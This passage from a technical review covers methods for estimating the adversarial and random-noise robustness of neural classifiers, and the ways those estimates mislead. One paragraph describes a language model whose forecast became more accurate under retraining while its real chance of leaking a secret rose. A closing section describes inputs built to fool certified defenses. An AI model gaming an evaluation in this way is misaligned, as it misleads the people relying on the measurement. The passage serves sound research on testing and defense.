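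Later work mostly describes CLEVER with suitable caution. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that it is not a certified lower bound, and *LipBaB* (2021) calls it a heuristic. CLEVER remains a reference point, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, presents it as the extreme value approach to the problem.

### Goodfellow's objection

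Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, and Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER fails too.

His construction starts with an ordinary, fragile network g and puts a staircase function h in front of it. The staircase rounds every input value up to the next of 255 levels, so the combined classifier g(h(x)) behaves almost exactly like g. But a staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, and a random point has zero probability of landing on one. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, so the estimated L is zero and the score rises to its maximum, R.

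The theory behind CLEVER requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step, so that the function meets this condition. As δ shrinks, the chance that a finite sample touches a ramp goes to zero. A run on photographs is likely to miss the ramps only if they are extremely narrow. A full run of CLEVER on a small photograph draws about 1.6 billion pixel values, and each one lands on a ramp with probability δ. With δ = 1/5, as in Goodfellow's illustration, practically every sample would touch a ramp. At δ = 10⁻¹¹, the chance that any sample does is below 2 percent.

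Goodfellow also argues that the condition always fails on a real computer, because finite precision turns every non-constant function into a step function. A more practical form of this problem is that, in common 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid unit with an input above about 17 outputs exactly 1 and has a computed slope of exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so the user cannot tell a good score from a failed calculation. Goodfellow cautions against treating an estimate of a bound as a bound.

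### The reply and what it leaves open

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers with white-box access, who know what their network does to its input. They compute gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule through the layers, so ordinary rounding does not make the gradients zero. This refutes the claim that finite precision always invalidates the score. They also take gradients of the scores before the softmax function, which avoids the flat parts of the softmax but does not address saturated sigmoid units inside the network, which Goodfellow had named. They qualify their assurance with "unless backpropagation fails".

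Some networks mask their gradients only close to each input. Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER samples many perturbed points and so probably reaches beyond the masked area. The geometry of high-dimensional balls supports their argument, since nearly all the sampled points lie far from the input. For the same reason, however, the sample misses any steep region close to the input.

A technique called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) handles staircase functions and similar steps. The network processes the rounded input as usual, but the gradient calculation treats the rounding as if it had changed nothing. A test on DenseNet, a 121-layer image classifier, used 100 images and two masking steps: cutting each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. Both steps lowered the scores, by 19 to 28 percent. For random target classes, the average fell from 0.356 to 0.262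 with fewer bits and to 0.278 with compression.

So BPDA removes the false gain in Goodfellow's example if the designer knows about the staircase. Goodfellow had already granted that an informed user might get reasonable estimates by removing it. But the resulting score applies to the network behind the staircase, and the bound does not carry over to the staircase and network combined. For example, cutting a colour value to 3 bits leaves steps of about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the margin after rounding is 1 and depends on a single pixel with slope 10, and that pixel is 0.001 from the edge of a step. The score is 1/10 = 0.1. But a change of 0.001 moves the rounded pixel by 0.125 and the margin by 1.25, which changes the decision. The score is a hundred times too high, even though the designer followed the recommended procedure.

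The reply's other extension replaces the steepest slope with the strongest curvature in the ball. For the curved margin in 100 dimensions, where the curvature is constant, the new bound equals the true distance of 0.62. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the two versions gave similar averages for the least likely target class, 0.057 and 0.051, compared with an attack distance of 0.310. But the strongest curvature is also a maximum estimated from a sample, so the sample can miss it in the same way.

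BPDA also needs a known step to work around, and Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, describes networks that learn to mask their gradients without one. Gomes trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. The trained network classified 77 percent of images correctly under a one-step attack, but none under an iterative attack with many smaller steps. This kind of masking may not inflate CLEVER. Gomes found that the loss in such networks rises sharply near the data points and then falls again, which implies steep slopes, and these lower the score if the sample includes them. The reply tested only masking by a known step, so it does not show whether learned masking inflates the score.

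### Forecasts checked against outcomes

The true minimum adversarial distance of a large classifier is rarely known, so it is hard to test how well CLEVER extrapolates. In recent work on language models, researchers test extrapolation more directly. They score a small set of queries, forecast the worst score in a much larger set, and then check the forecast against the larger set.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) estimated the probability p that a model produces a harmful output for each query. They converted each p to a score, −log(−log p), because extreme value theory suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and extended it to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.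 The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for 70 percent of its 7,725 queries, based on the other 30 percent. But the queries consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. If the split was random, nearly every original had paraphrases in both parts, so the test could show little about what happens when the sample lacks a whole kind of input. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) finds that a small test set is enough to estimate how often a network that approximates a function makes large errors, but this result also concerns errors of a kind that the test set contains.

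Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of Jones and colleagues' forecast into random noise, curvature in a line assumed to be straight, and an "occupancy" term for rare, high-risk inputs that occur in the large set but not in the small one. The occupancy term always shifts the forecast towards lower risk, and it corresponds to the steep region that CLEVER's sample misses. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven language models they tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

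These results apply only partly to classifiers. The forecasts concern random queries, and Jones and colleagues exclude adversaries who adapt to the model. CLEVER's task is also harder because it must estimate the endpoint of the distribution, not just the largest value in a sample a hundred times bigger. Schwarzer and Niekum's argument about the limits of forecasting does apply. If common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict the rare ones, so a better curve fit would not fix CLEVER.

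Their remedy is to retrain the model until the forecast is accurate. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, retraining cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. In an earlier version without a safeguard, the forecast also became more accurate, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. A designer who trained a classifier to make CLEVER accurate would run the same risk, because making the margin steep everywhere also makes its steepest slope easy to estimate.

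## Estimates from simulating rare failures

CLEVER draws its samples at random and extrapolates to slopes that they may have missed. Rare-event simulation moves the samples towards inputs where the classifier fails. Its estimate of the failure probability can still be far too low if the samples miss a region where the classifier fails.

### The cost of plain sampling

A failure with probability p occurs on average once in 1/p noisy copies, or about once in 32,000 for the linear classifier. Estimating p to within 10 percent takes about 100 failures, because the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the corresponding rule that plain sampling needs 10ʳ⁺² copies if p is near 10⁻ʳ. The linear classifier therefore needs about 3 million copies. A failure with p =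 10⁻¹² needs 10¹⁴, which would take over 200 years at the speed Han and colleagues measured on a graphics processor.

Such small probabilities can matter in practice. A camera that classifies 30 frames per second processes almost a billion frames a year, so a fleet of a thousand cameras with a failure probability of 10⁻¹² per frame would have about one failure a year.

### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

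Importance splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951 to study how particles pass through matter, breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. Before noise can push the linear classifier's margin from 2 to below zero, it has to push it below 1.36, then 0.84, 0.46 and 0.14. One noisy copy in ten gets below the first level, and one in ten of those gets below the next. Of the copies below 0.14, about 32 percent fail. Multiplying these shares gives the failure probability:

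0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.32 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵

Webb and colleagues set the levels during the simulation. They typically start with 10,000 noisy copies and set the first level so that a tenth of the copies have margins below it. They replace the rest with duplicates of that tenth. Each copy then makes up to 1,000 small random moves, and the algorithm undoes any move that takes the margin back above the level. These moves spread the duplicates out so that they again resemble independent draws of noise with margins below the level. The procedure repeats until the level reaches zero. This would never end with a perfectly robust classifier, so Webb and colleagues stop and report a probability of zero once the running estimate falls below a threshold. In one experiment this threshold was e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

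One test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the network's 500 specified properties could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion samples missed eight. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

Splitting sometimes needs more queries than plain sampling. With 10,000 copies and 1,000 moves each, every stage takes 10 million queries. The linear example would take about 40 million, over ten times as many as plain sampling needs for a 10 percent error. At p = 10⁻¹², however, splitting needs around 110 million queries, far fewer than the 10¹⁴ that plain sampling needs.

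### The Last Particle algorithm

Tit and colleagues use a variant called Last Particle to answer the simpler question of whether the failure probability is above or below a critical value that the tester chooses.

1. The tester chooses the number of particles N, the critical probability and an error level. From these the algorithm calculates m, the maximum number of iterations.
2. It draws N noisy copies of the input, the particles.
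3. It finds the particle with the largest margin, which is the one furthest from failing, and makes that margin the current level.
4. If the level is below zero, every particle is a failure. The algorithm stops and rejects the classifier at this input. It also returns an estimate of the failure probability, (1 − 1/N)ᵏ⁻¹, where k is the number of the current iteration.
5. Otherwise it discards that particle and replaces it with a copy of another one, picked at random.
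6. It refreshes the copy with t small random moves, undoing any move that does not keep the margin below the level.
7. It goes back to step 3. If m iterations pass without a rejection, the classifier passes.

For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, each move in step 6 replaces the particle's noise x with (x + s × fresh noise)/√(1 + s²). The division keeps the variance at 1. Moves with a small s hardly change the particle, and the algorithm usually has to undo moves with a large s, so it adjusts s as it runs. For other kinds of noise, it makes the moves on Gaussian variables and converts the result.

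The limit m comes from a theorem about how fast the level falls. If refreshing works perfectly, each iteration multiplies the probability of getting below the level by a random factor whose logarithm averages −1/N. With two particles, the typical factor is 0.61, and reaching a region of probability 10⁻³⁰ takes 138 iterations on average. The number of iterations follows a Poisson distribution, and only 1 percent of runs need more than 167. So if the algorithm has not rejected the classifier after 167 iterations, the tester can conclude that the failure probability is below 10⁻³⁰, with a 1 percent risk of error.

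Each iteration uses t queries. With t = 40, the test needs at most about 6,700 queries, whereas plain sampling would need more than 10³⁰ clean copies to support the same conclusion. The limit on iterations grows only logarithmically as the critical probability falls, and is 64 for a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Using 20 particles raises the limit for 10⁻³⁰ to 1,470 iterations, but the test then separates probabilities just above the critical value from those just below it more sharply.

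The estimate that accompanies a rejection is much less reliable than the rejection. In the linear example, half of all two-particle runs take at least 21 iterations to reach the failures, so they return at most 0.5²¹, or 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than a sixtieth of the true value. The estimator is still unbiased, because occasional runs return values high enough to raise the average to the true value. For a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰, half of the runs return about 10⁻¹⁴ or less, and only about 3 percent return the true value or higher. A designer who wants a typical value should calculate e^(−21/2) from the same 21 iterations, which gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁵.

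### Results on aircraft, digits and photographs

Tit and colleagues say that the algorithm "certifies" a network, but a network that passes can still fail, because a pass only limits how common failures can be. Their comparisons with formal verifiers show how much this matters.

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Testing five properties on each network gives 225 cases. Tit and colleagues compared Last Particle, set to a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, against a complete verifier from the ERAN benchmark. Last Particle passed all 107 cases that the verifier certified, but also 9 of the 112 that it rejected. Last Particle reached a decision on the other six cases, which the verifier could not settle. Ten repeated runs gave identical decisions.

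Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a critical probability that was not low enough, but this is probably not the full explanation. The networks have only five inputs, so a roughly cubic region with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would have sides 10⁻¹⁰ times as long as the input range, which is finer than common 32-bit arithmetic can resolve. The failures may lie in extremely thin slivers, or the particles may not have moved far enough to reach them. The repeated runs cannot distinguish between these explanations, because every run would miss an inaccessible region.

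On MNIST digits, Tit and colleagues compared Last Particle with DeepPoly, a sound but incomplete verifier. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the noise changed each one by a random amount up to a fixed limit. The critical probability was 10⁻³⁵.

| Largest change per pixel | DeepPoly certifies | Last Particle passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

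The true share of robust images lies between the two columns. DeepPoly certifies an image only if it can prove robustness, so at a limit of 0.1 at least 22 percent are robust. Last Particle never rejects a robust image, because a robust image has no failures to find, so at most 85 percent are robust. The 63 percent in between could be robust images for which DeepPoly's bounds are too loose, or fragile images with failures too rare for Last Particle to find. Webb and colleagues describe the same pair of bounds for their method.

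Suppose a classifier has a linear margin and gives all 784 pixels weights of equal size. If each pixel changes randomly by up to 0.1, the probability that the margin falls by more than about 12 of the standard deviations this noise produces is below 10⁻³⁵. An attacker who changes every pixel by the full 0.1 in the harmful direction reduces the margin by 48 standard deviations. An image with a margin of 20 standard deviations therefore passes the test easily but has no protection against this attack. Lowering the critical probability to 10⁻³⁵ makes the test look more like a proof, but designers rarely need so low a limit for random noise, and it still doesn't rule out a successful attack. Webb and colleagues caution that their method may miss failures that an adversary could exploit.

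The test also runs on large networks. For ImageNet photographs, with a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵, it averaged 1,037 to 1,537 queries per image, which took 15 to 34 seconds. With random changes of up to 0.06 per pixel, 50 percent of the images passed on MobileNet and 59 percent on ResNet-50.

### Too few refreshing moves

The 1 percent error level assumes that each refreshed particle is independent of the one it was copied from, which is exactly true only in the limit of infinitely many moves. Tit and colleagues prove that the error from imperfect refreshing shrinks exponentially as the number of moves, t, grows, but they do not establish how many moves a particular network needs.

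Splitting can greatly underestimate the probability of failure. The same researchers, Tit, Furon and Rousset, later ran Webb and colleagues' splitting method with different numbers of moves (*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, 2023). On an MNIST network with a failure probability of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, the estimates were far too low when each copy made few moves, and they approached the reference value only with 500 moves or more. On ResNet18 with ImageNet photographs, the reference probability was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, but splitting returned zero, which a designer would have read as a sign of robustness, even with the largest numbers of moves and particles that they tried.

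Webb and colleagues had found close agreement with plain sampling, but they could check this only where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. The 2023 tests covered rarer failures. They also have weaknesses, since the reference values come from long runs of the researchers' own new method and most of the splitting runs used far fewer than 10,000 copies. But the error is plausibly caused by duplicates that barely move. These stay near their ancestors, so most runs explore only a small part of the region below each level. As with the two-particle estimate, most runs then give estimates that are too low, and a few give very high ones.

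These results do not prove that 40 moves were too few for Last Particle, which proceeds in much smaller stages. If 40 were too few, the test would probably err by passing fragile classifiers. Particles that hardly move are slow to reach the failures, and any classifier passes if the particles do not reach them within m iterations.

In 2023, Tit and colleagues proposed a method that guides the moves with gradients. It gives each noisy copy with a positive margin a weight of e^(−β × margin), instead of imposing a strict level, and gradually raises β so that copies far from failing lose influence. Because the weights change smoothly, the algorithm can use the slope of the margin to steer copies towards failures. On the MNIST network, 10 of these moves were enough, whereas ordinary splitting needed 500. Designers can compute the gradients, which gives them an advantage over outsiders who can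 only query the model. The method does not work for classifiers without useful gradients, such as random forests, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many copies.

### The first-order reliability method

Structural engineers often avoid simulation by looking for the most likely way a structure could fail. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) describes the first-order reliability method (FORM). The engineer first rescales the random variables so that each is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation 1. An optimisation algorithm then finds the failing point closest to the centre, and the engineer replaces the boundary of the failure region with a flat surface through that point. If the point lies β standard deviations from the centre, the estimated failure probability is Φ(−β).

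For a classifier under Gaussian noise, β is the minimum adversarial distance divided by the noise standard deviation. In the linear example, β is 4 and the first-order reliability method (FORM) gives the exact failure probability. An adversarial attack that looks for the smallest perturbation can therefore perform nearly all of the FORM calculation. A software package from Thales' *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024) lets users find the failing point with attacks from a standard library.

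The computation required hardly depends on how rare the failures are, but the estimate depends heavily on the quality of the attack. If the attack on the linear classifier finds a failing point at distance 2.5 instead of 2, then β is 5 and the estimate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A distance 25 percent too long makes the estimated probability 110 times too small. The attack can only overestimate the distance to the closest failing point, so this error always makes the classifier look safer than it is.

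*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) identifies three situations in which a gradient-based attack fails to find any adversarial examples although the classifier may not be robust. In one, the predicted class scores so far above the others that the loss the attack is meant to increase is almost zero, which leaves little gradient to follow. Aiming the attack at the second most likely class was generally the best remedy.

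Even with a perfect search, FORM still has the error that comes from treating the boundary of the failure region as flat. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) classes both FORM and its second-order version, which adds curvature, as local methods. Both describe the failure region from a single point. For the curved margin in 100 dimensions, FORM estimated a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the true probability was 0.48.

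### Importance sampling guided by an attack

Importance sampling uses the failing point as a starting place for simulation. The tester draws noise from a different distribution, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change with weights. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), which applies the method to agents that seldom fail, writes out the estimator. For n draws it is

estimate = (1/n) × the sum, over all failing draws, of (density under the real noise) / (density under the new noise)

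In the linear example, the tester can centre the new noise on the nearest failing point, four standard deviations away. Half of the draws then fail. A draw at the boundary has a weight of e⁻⁸, about 0.0003, and draws beyond it have smaller weights. About 450 draws give an error of 10 percent, compared with the 3 million that plain sampling needs.

In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use adversarial attacks to guide the choice of the new distribution, so a better attack makes a better robustness estimator. They report accurate estimates for a variety of models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that the method relies on an effective attack and cannot handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet.

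The curved margin suggests one reason why high dimensions cause problems. At s = 1, most failures are far from the nearest failing point, because they result from the total length of the noise. If the tester centres the new noise on this point, nearly every draw fails, but almost all the weights are tiny and a few rare draws account for most of the total. A typical run with 1,000 draws returns about 0.003, less than a hundredth of the true value of 0.48, even though the attack found the nearest failing point exactly.

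### A missed failure region

An attack can also lead the estimator to the wrong region. Suppose that only the noise along one direction matters, and that the classifier fails if this noise exceeds 4 standard deviations on one side or 3 on the other. The true failure probability is

Φ(−4) + Φ(−3) = 0.00003 + 0.00135 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻³

Suppose that the margin slopes down from the input towards the further region, but stays level towards the nearer one and then drops suddenly. An attack that follows the gradient finds only the further region, at 4. FORM then returns Φ(−4), or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 44 times too low. Importance sampling centred on the same point returns almost the same figure, because the nearer region is 7 standard deviations from the new centre and only about one draw in 800 billion reaches it.

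The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because a draw from the missed region would have an average weight of about a billion, just enough to make up for its rarity. But no such draw occurs in practice. The tester gets an estimate from 450 draws with a calculated error of 10 percent, and another 450 draws give a similar estimate. Arief, Cen and colleagues, who work on simulated tests of self-driving cars, warn that rare failures can lead to serious underestimates of risk that are hard to detect.

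The usual remedy is to find every important failing point. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses "dominating points", each of which is the most likely failing point in its part of the failure region. The algorithm finds the most likely failing point overall, removes the half-space beyond it, and repeats the search until no failures remain. It then draws noise centred on all these points. In the two-sided example, it would find the region at 3 first and then the one at 4. If half of the draws came from each centre, about 740 draws would give the correct probability to within 10 percent. The searches use mixed integer programming, an exact optimisation technique that works for random forests and common types of neural network but can take too much computation for large ones.

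*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the full set is often unnecessary. Missing a minor region increases the estimator's variance enormously, but only through draws that a simulation of reasonable size will almost never make. The two-sided example supports this argument when the attack finds the region at 3 and misses the one at 4, since the estimate is then only 2 percent too low. The tester still needs to find the most likely failing point, however, and an attack on a neural network cannot guarantee that.

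Their result is also asymptotic. As failures become rarer, the nearest region accounts for nearly all of the probability, but at a fixed noise level, many slightly more distant regions can have a higher combined probability. Suppose the classifier has one failure region at 3 standard deviations and another 1,000 at 4, all in mutually perpendicular directions. The nearest region has a probability of 0.135 percent, and the others together have about 3.1 percent. Even with the correct nearest point, FORM would return a probability 24 times too low. Bai and colleagues caution about underestimation and recommend the traditional criteria wherever the tester can find all the dominating points.

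Plain sampling can partly check the estimate. In the two-sided example, 10,000 ordinary noisy copies would contain about 14 failures, while an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ predicts fewer than one. This check does not depend on the attack, but it can find a missed region only if ordinary noise reaches that region fairly often. If the missed region had a probability of 10⁻⁹, the classifier would almost certainly keep its original decision on all 10,000 copies.

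## Guarantees applied outside the conditions they assume

A robustness estimate can be wrong because the estimator missed a failure region, but people can also draw a false conclusion from a correct estimate. They may assume that a result for fifty test images holds for the whole classifier, or rely on a result for random noise when they face attackers. People can make these errors with every kind of robustness estimator, including those with sound mathematics.

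### From tested inputs to the whole classifier

A common robustness test sets a tolerance, such as failure on 10 percent of noisy copies, and reports the share of test images that stay within it. A reader could easily mistake this share for the chance that the classifier gets the next noisy image right. If the share is 95 percent, that chance could be as low as 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5 percent, because the images that pass may still fail on up to 10 percent of their copies and the others may fail on all of them. It could also be almost 99.5 percent, if the passing images never fail and the others only just exceed the tolerance.

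Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, argue that scores of this kind can overstate robustness for this reason. A tester can also raise the score by tolerating more failures, without changing the classifier. Mu and Lim propose to report "tower robustness" instead, which is the chance that the classifier correctly labels a random perturbation of a random input. They derive a lower bound for it:

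tower robustness > (1 − κ) × (s − α) / (1 + α)

Here κ is the tolerance, s is the share of inputs that pass a statistical test for staying within that tolerance, and α is the test's error rate. With s at 95 percent and both κ and α at their default of 10 percent, the bound is 69.5 percent. A sign error in the derivation makes this bound looser than necessary. The denominator should be 1 − α, which raises the bound to 85 percent.

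Stricter settings also help. On CIFAR-10, the best of six networks that Mu and Lim tested reached a bound of over 90.6 percent, which their formula cannot produce at the default settings. They did not compare the older scores with the networks' actual failures, so their experiments do not show how large the gap is in practice.

A tester can measure tower robustness more simply, and without a tolerance, by perturbing each of 10,000 fresh images once at random and counting the errors. If the classifier gets 500 wrong, its error rate is within about half a percentage point of 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

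An upper limit on the failure rate calculated from independent trials assumes that every trial uses a new image. Suppose that 2 percent of images fail under almost any noise and the rest never fail. A tester picks 50 images and makes 300 noisy copies of each. The sample has a 36 percent chance of containing no fragile image, in which case none of the 15,000 copies fails. If the tester treats the copies as 15,000 independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.02 percent, one hundredth of the true rate. Fifty images without a failure support an upper limit of about 6 percent.

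### Clean runs and exact intervals

Even at a single image, the usual formula for a confidence interval can fail badly. The 95 percent normal interval for a failure probability is

observed rate ± 1.96 × √( observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of trials )

If a classifier makes no errors on 300 noisy copies of an input, its observed failure rate is zero, and the normal-approximation confidence interval around that rate has zero width. Taken literally, this means the classifier is certain never to fail, which 300 trials cannot establish.

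An exact binomial interval avoids this by calculating directly from the probability of the observed result. If the failure probability is p, the chance of 300 clean copies is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds 0.99 percent. The tester can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 1 percent. When some copies fail, the upper limit is the value of p that gives a 5 percent chance of seeing that many failures or fewer, which is about 2.1 percent for 2 failures in 300 copies. This finite-sample guarantee assumes only that the trials are independent and have the same failure probability.

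The normal interval depends on the central limit theorem, whose guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* against using the interval for language-model benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time.

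That shortfall looks mild because the true accuracies were drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. Good classifiers have failure probabilities close to zero, where the normal interval does much worse. If the true value is 0.1 percent, 74 percent of runs with 300 copies contain no failures and produce an interval of zero width that excludes the true value. The "95 percent" interval therefore contains the true value only about 26 percent of the time.

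Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide and prefer the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. This is reasonable for comparing benchmark scores. For a safety claim, the exact interval has the advantage that its coverage never falls below the stated level, whatever the true failure probability. The difference is small. After 300 clean copies, the one-sided Wilson limit is 0.89 percent and the exact limit is 0.99 percent.

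Mu and Lim also recommend exact tests, but they misread their example of a misleading approximation. In the example, two of 30 copies fail, the tolerance is 1 percent, and the approximate interval for the failure rate starts at 1.5 percent. They treat this as a pass, although an interval wholly above the tolerance is evidence that the classifier fails.

Some sample-size rules are safe but wasteful. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, prove that if N noisy copies all keep the correct decision, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

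N ≥ (2/ε) × ( ln(1/δ) + 1 )

The rule holds for any network and any noise distribution. It requires 800 clean copies to establish a limit of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, while the exact binomial calculation requires 299. In the experiments on handwritten digits, each test covers only one randomly chosen rival class, so a clean result does not rule out a change to one of the other eight digits.

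### Randomized smoothing

The choice of interval matters even more when a certificate depends on it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) convert robustness to random noise into protection against the worst perturbation. They build a smoothed classifier from an ordinary trained network, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the class that the base classifier picks most often.

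Let p be the probability that the base classifier picks the top class under noise with standard deviation σ. If p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed classifier's decision, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The proof considers every possible base classifier with the same p. When the input moves, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the share of copies in the top class can fall. It falls fastest if the base classifier is linear and its decision boundary is at right angles to the movement. Even then the share stays above one half until the input has moved by R. The result therefore needs no assumption about the network's slopes or curvature. For the linear classifier with a minimum adversarial distance of 2, σ was 0.5 and p was Φ(4), so R is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is exactly right.

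In practice the tester has to estimate p from samples. If all copies agreed, the normal interval would give a lower limit of 1 for p, and the certified radius would be infinite. Cohen and colleagues instead use a one-sided exact limit, which is α^(1/n) when all n copies agree, where α is the permitted chance of error. The table gives the resulting radius for α = 0.001, the value they chose.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Certified radius |
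|---|---|
| 300 | 2.0 × σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2 × σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8 × σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3 × σ |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. In the linear example, about three of 100,000 copies fail, so the certified radius is about 1.8. Cohen and colleagues decided against Webb and colleagues' rare-event simulation, which might have reached small failure probabilities with less computation, because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

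On ImageNet, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 correctly labelled and certified 49 percent of the test images, and their best for a radius of 3 did so for 12 percent.

Randomized smoothing certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. Suppose the base classifier misclassifies inputs in a region 0.001 away from the original input, and the region is too thin for the noise to hit. The base classifier then gives all 100,000 noisy copies of the input the same label, and with σ = 0.5 the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 1.9. A designer who runs this test and then deploys the base classifier because it is faster has no certificate for the deployed model.

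The permitted error probability, α, also applies to each certificate separately. At α = 0.001, a tester who certifies all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set should allow for up to ten false certificates on average.

In use, the smoothed classifier samples again for each decision and abstains if no class is clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12 percent of images when it used 100 noisy copies and on 1 percent when it used 10,000. The certificate protects against wrong decisions but not abstentions, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the classifier abstain much more often with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius.

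### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Without smoothing, a low failure probability gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If the failure probability is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million independent tries is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent

A million tries take a little over a minute at the speed Han and colleagues measured on a graphics processor. A directed search may need far fewer. For a linear classifier with this failure probability, the decision boundary is 4.75 standard deviations of noise from the input, and an attacker who knows the gradient can cross it on the first try.

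Readers can miss this difference when a radius is called "certified". Anderson and Sojoudi compute certified radii for uniform random noise. For networks with ReLU units, their radii are about 7 to 44 times as large as those from PROVEN, an earlier method for random noise whose results stay close to the worst-case radius. Although Anderson and Sojoudi make clear that their certificates concern random noise, a reader who compares only the radii might conclude that the network withstands attacks 44 times as large. The result means only that failures are rare under random noise within the larger region.

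A certificate against chosen perturbations holds for one norm, but an attacker may use another. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how researchers present certified robustness, gives a formula for converting between norms. For an input with d values, a Euclidean certificate of radius R covers changes of up to R/√d to every value. For a photograph with 3,072 values and R = 0.5, that is 0.009, or about 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Researchers often test CIFAR-10 classifiers against changes of up to 8 steps per value. Such a change can have a Euclidean length of 1.7, more than three times the certified radius. Rotating or shifting an image can produce an even larger change in either norm, even if a person sees the same object.

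### Inputs built to look certified

Attackers can also exploit the certificate. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images so that a certified classifier mislabelled them and still issued certificates, which they call "spoofed". In one example, the classifier labels a photograph of a black swan as a hook and certifies the decision.

The certificate in such a case is formally correct, because no image within the certified radius of the submitted image gets a different label. But it does not guarantee that the label is right or that the submitted image is the original. The attacker has moved the image by more than the certified radius, into the interior of a region where the classifier consistently gives the wrong label. People may not notice, because a smooth change to a whole image can have a large Euclidean norm and still be hard to see.

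Ghiasi and colleagues compared the average certified radii of natural and manipulated images under randomized smoothing:

| Images | σ | Natural | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

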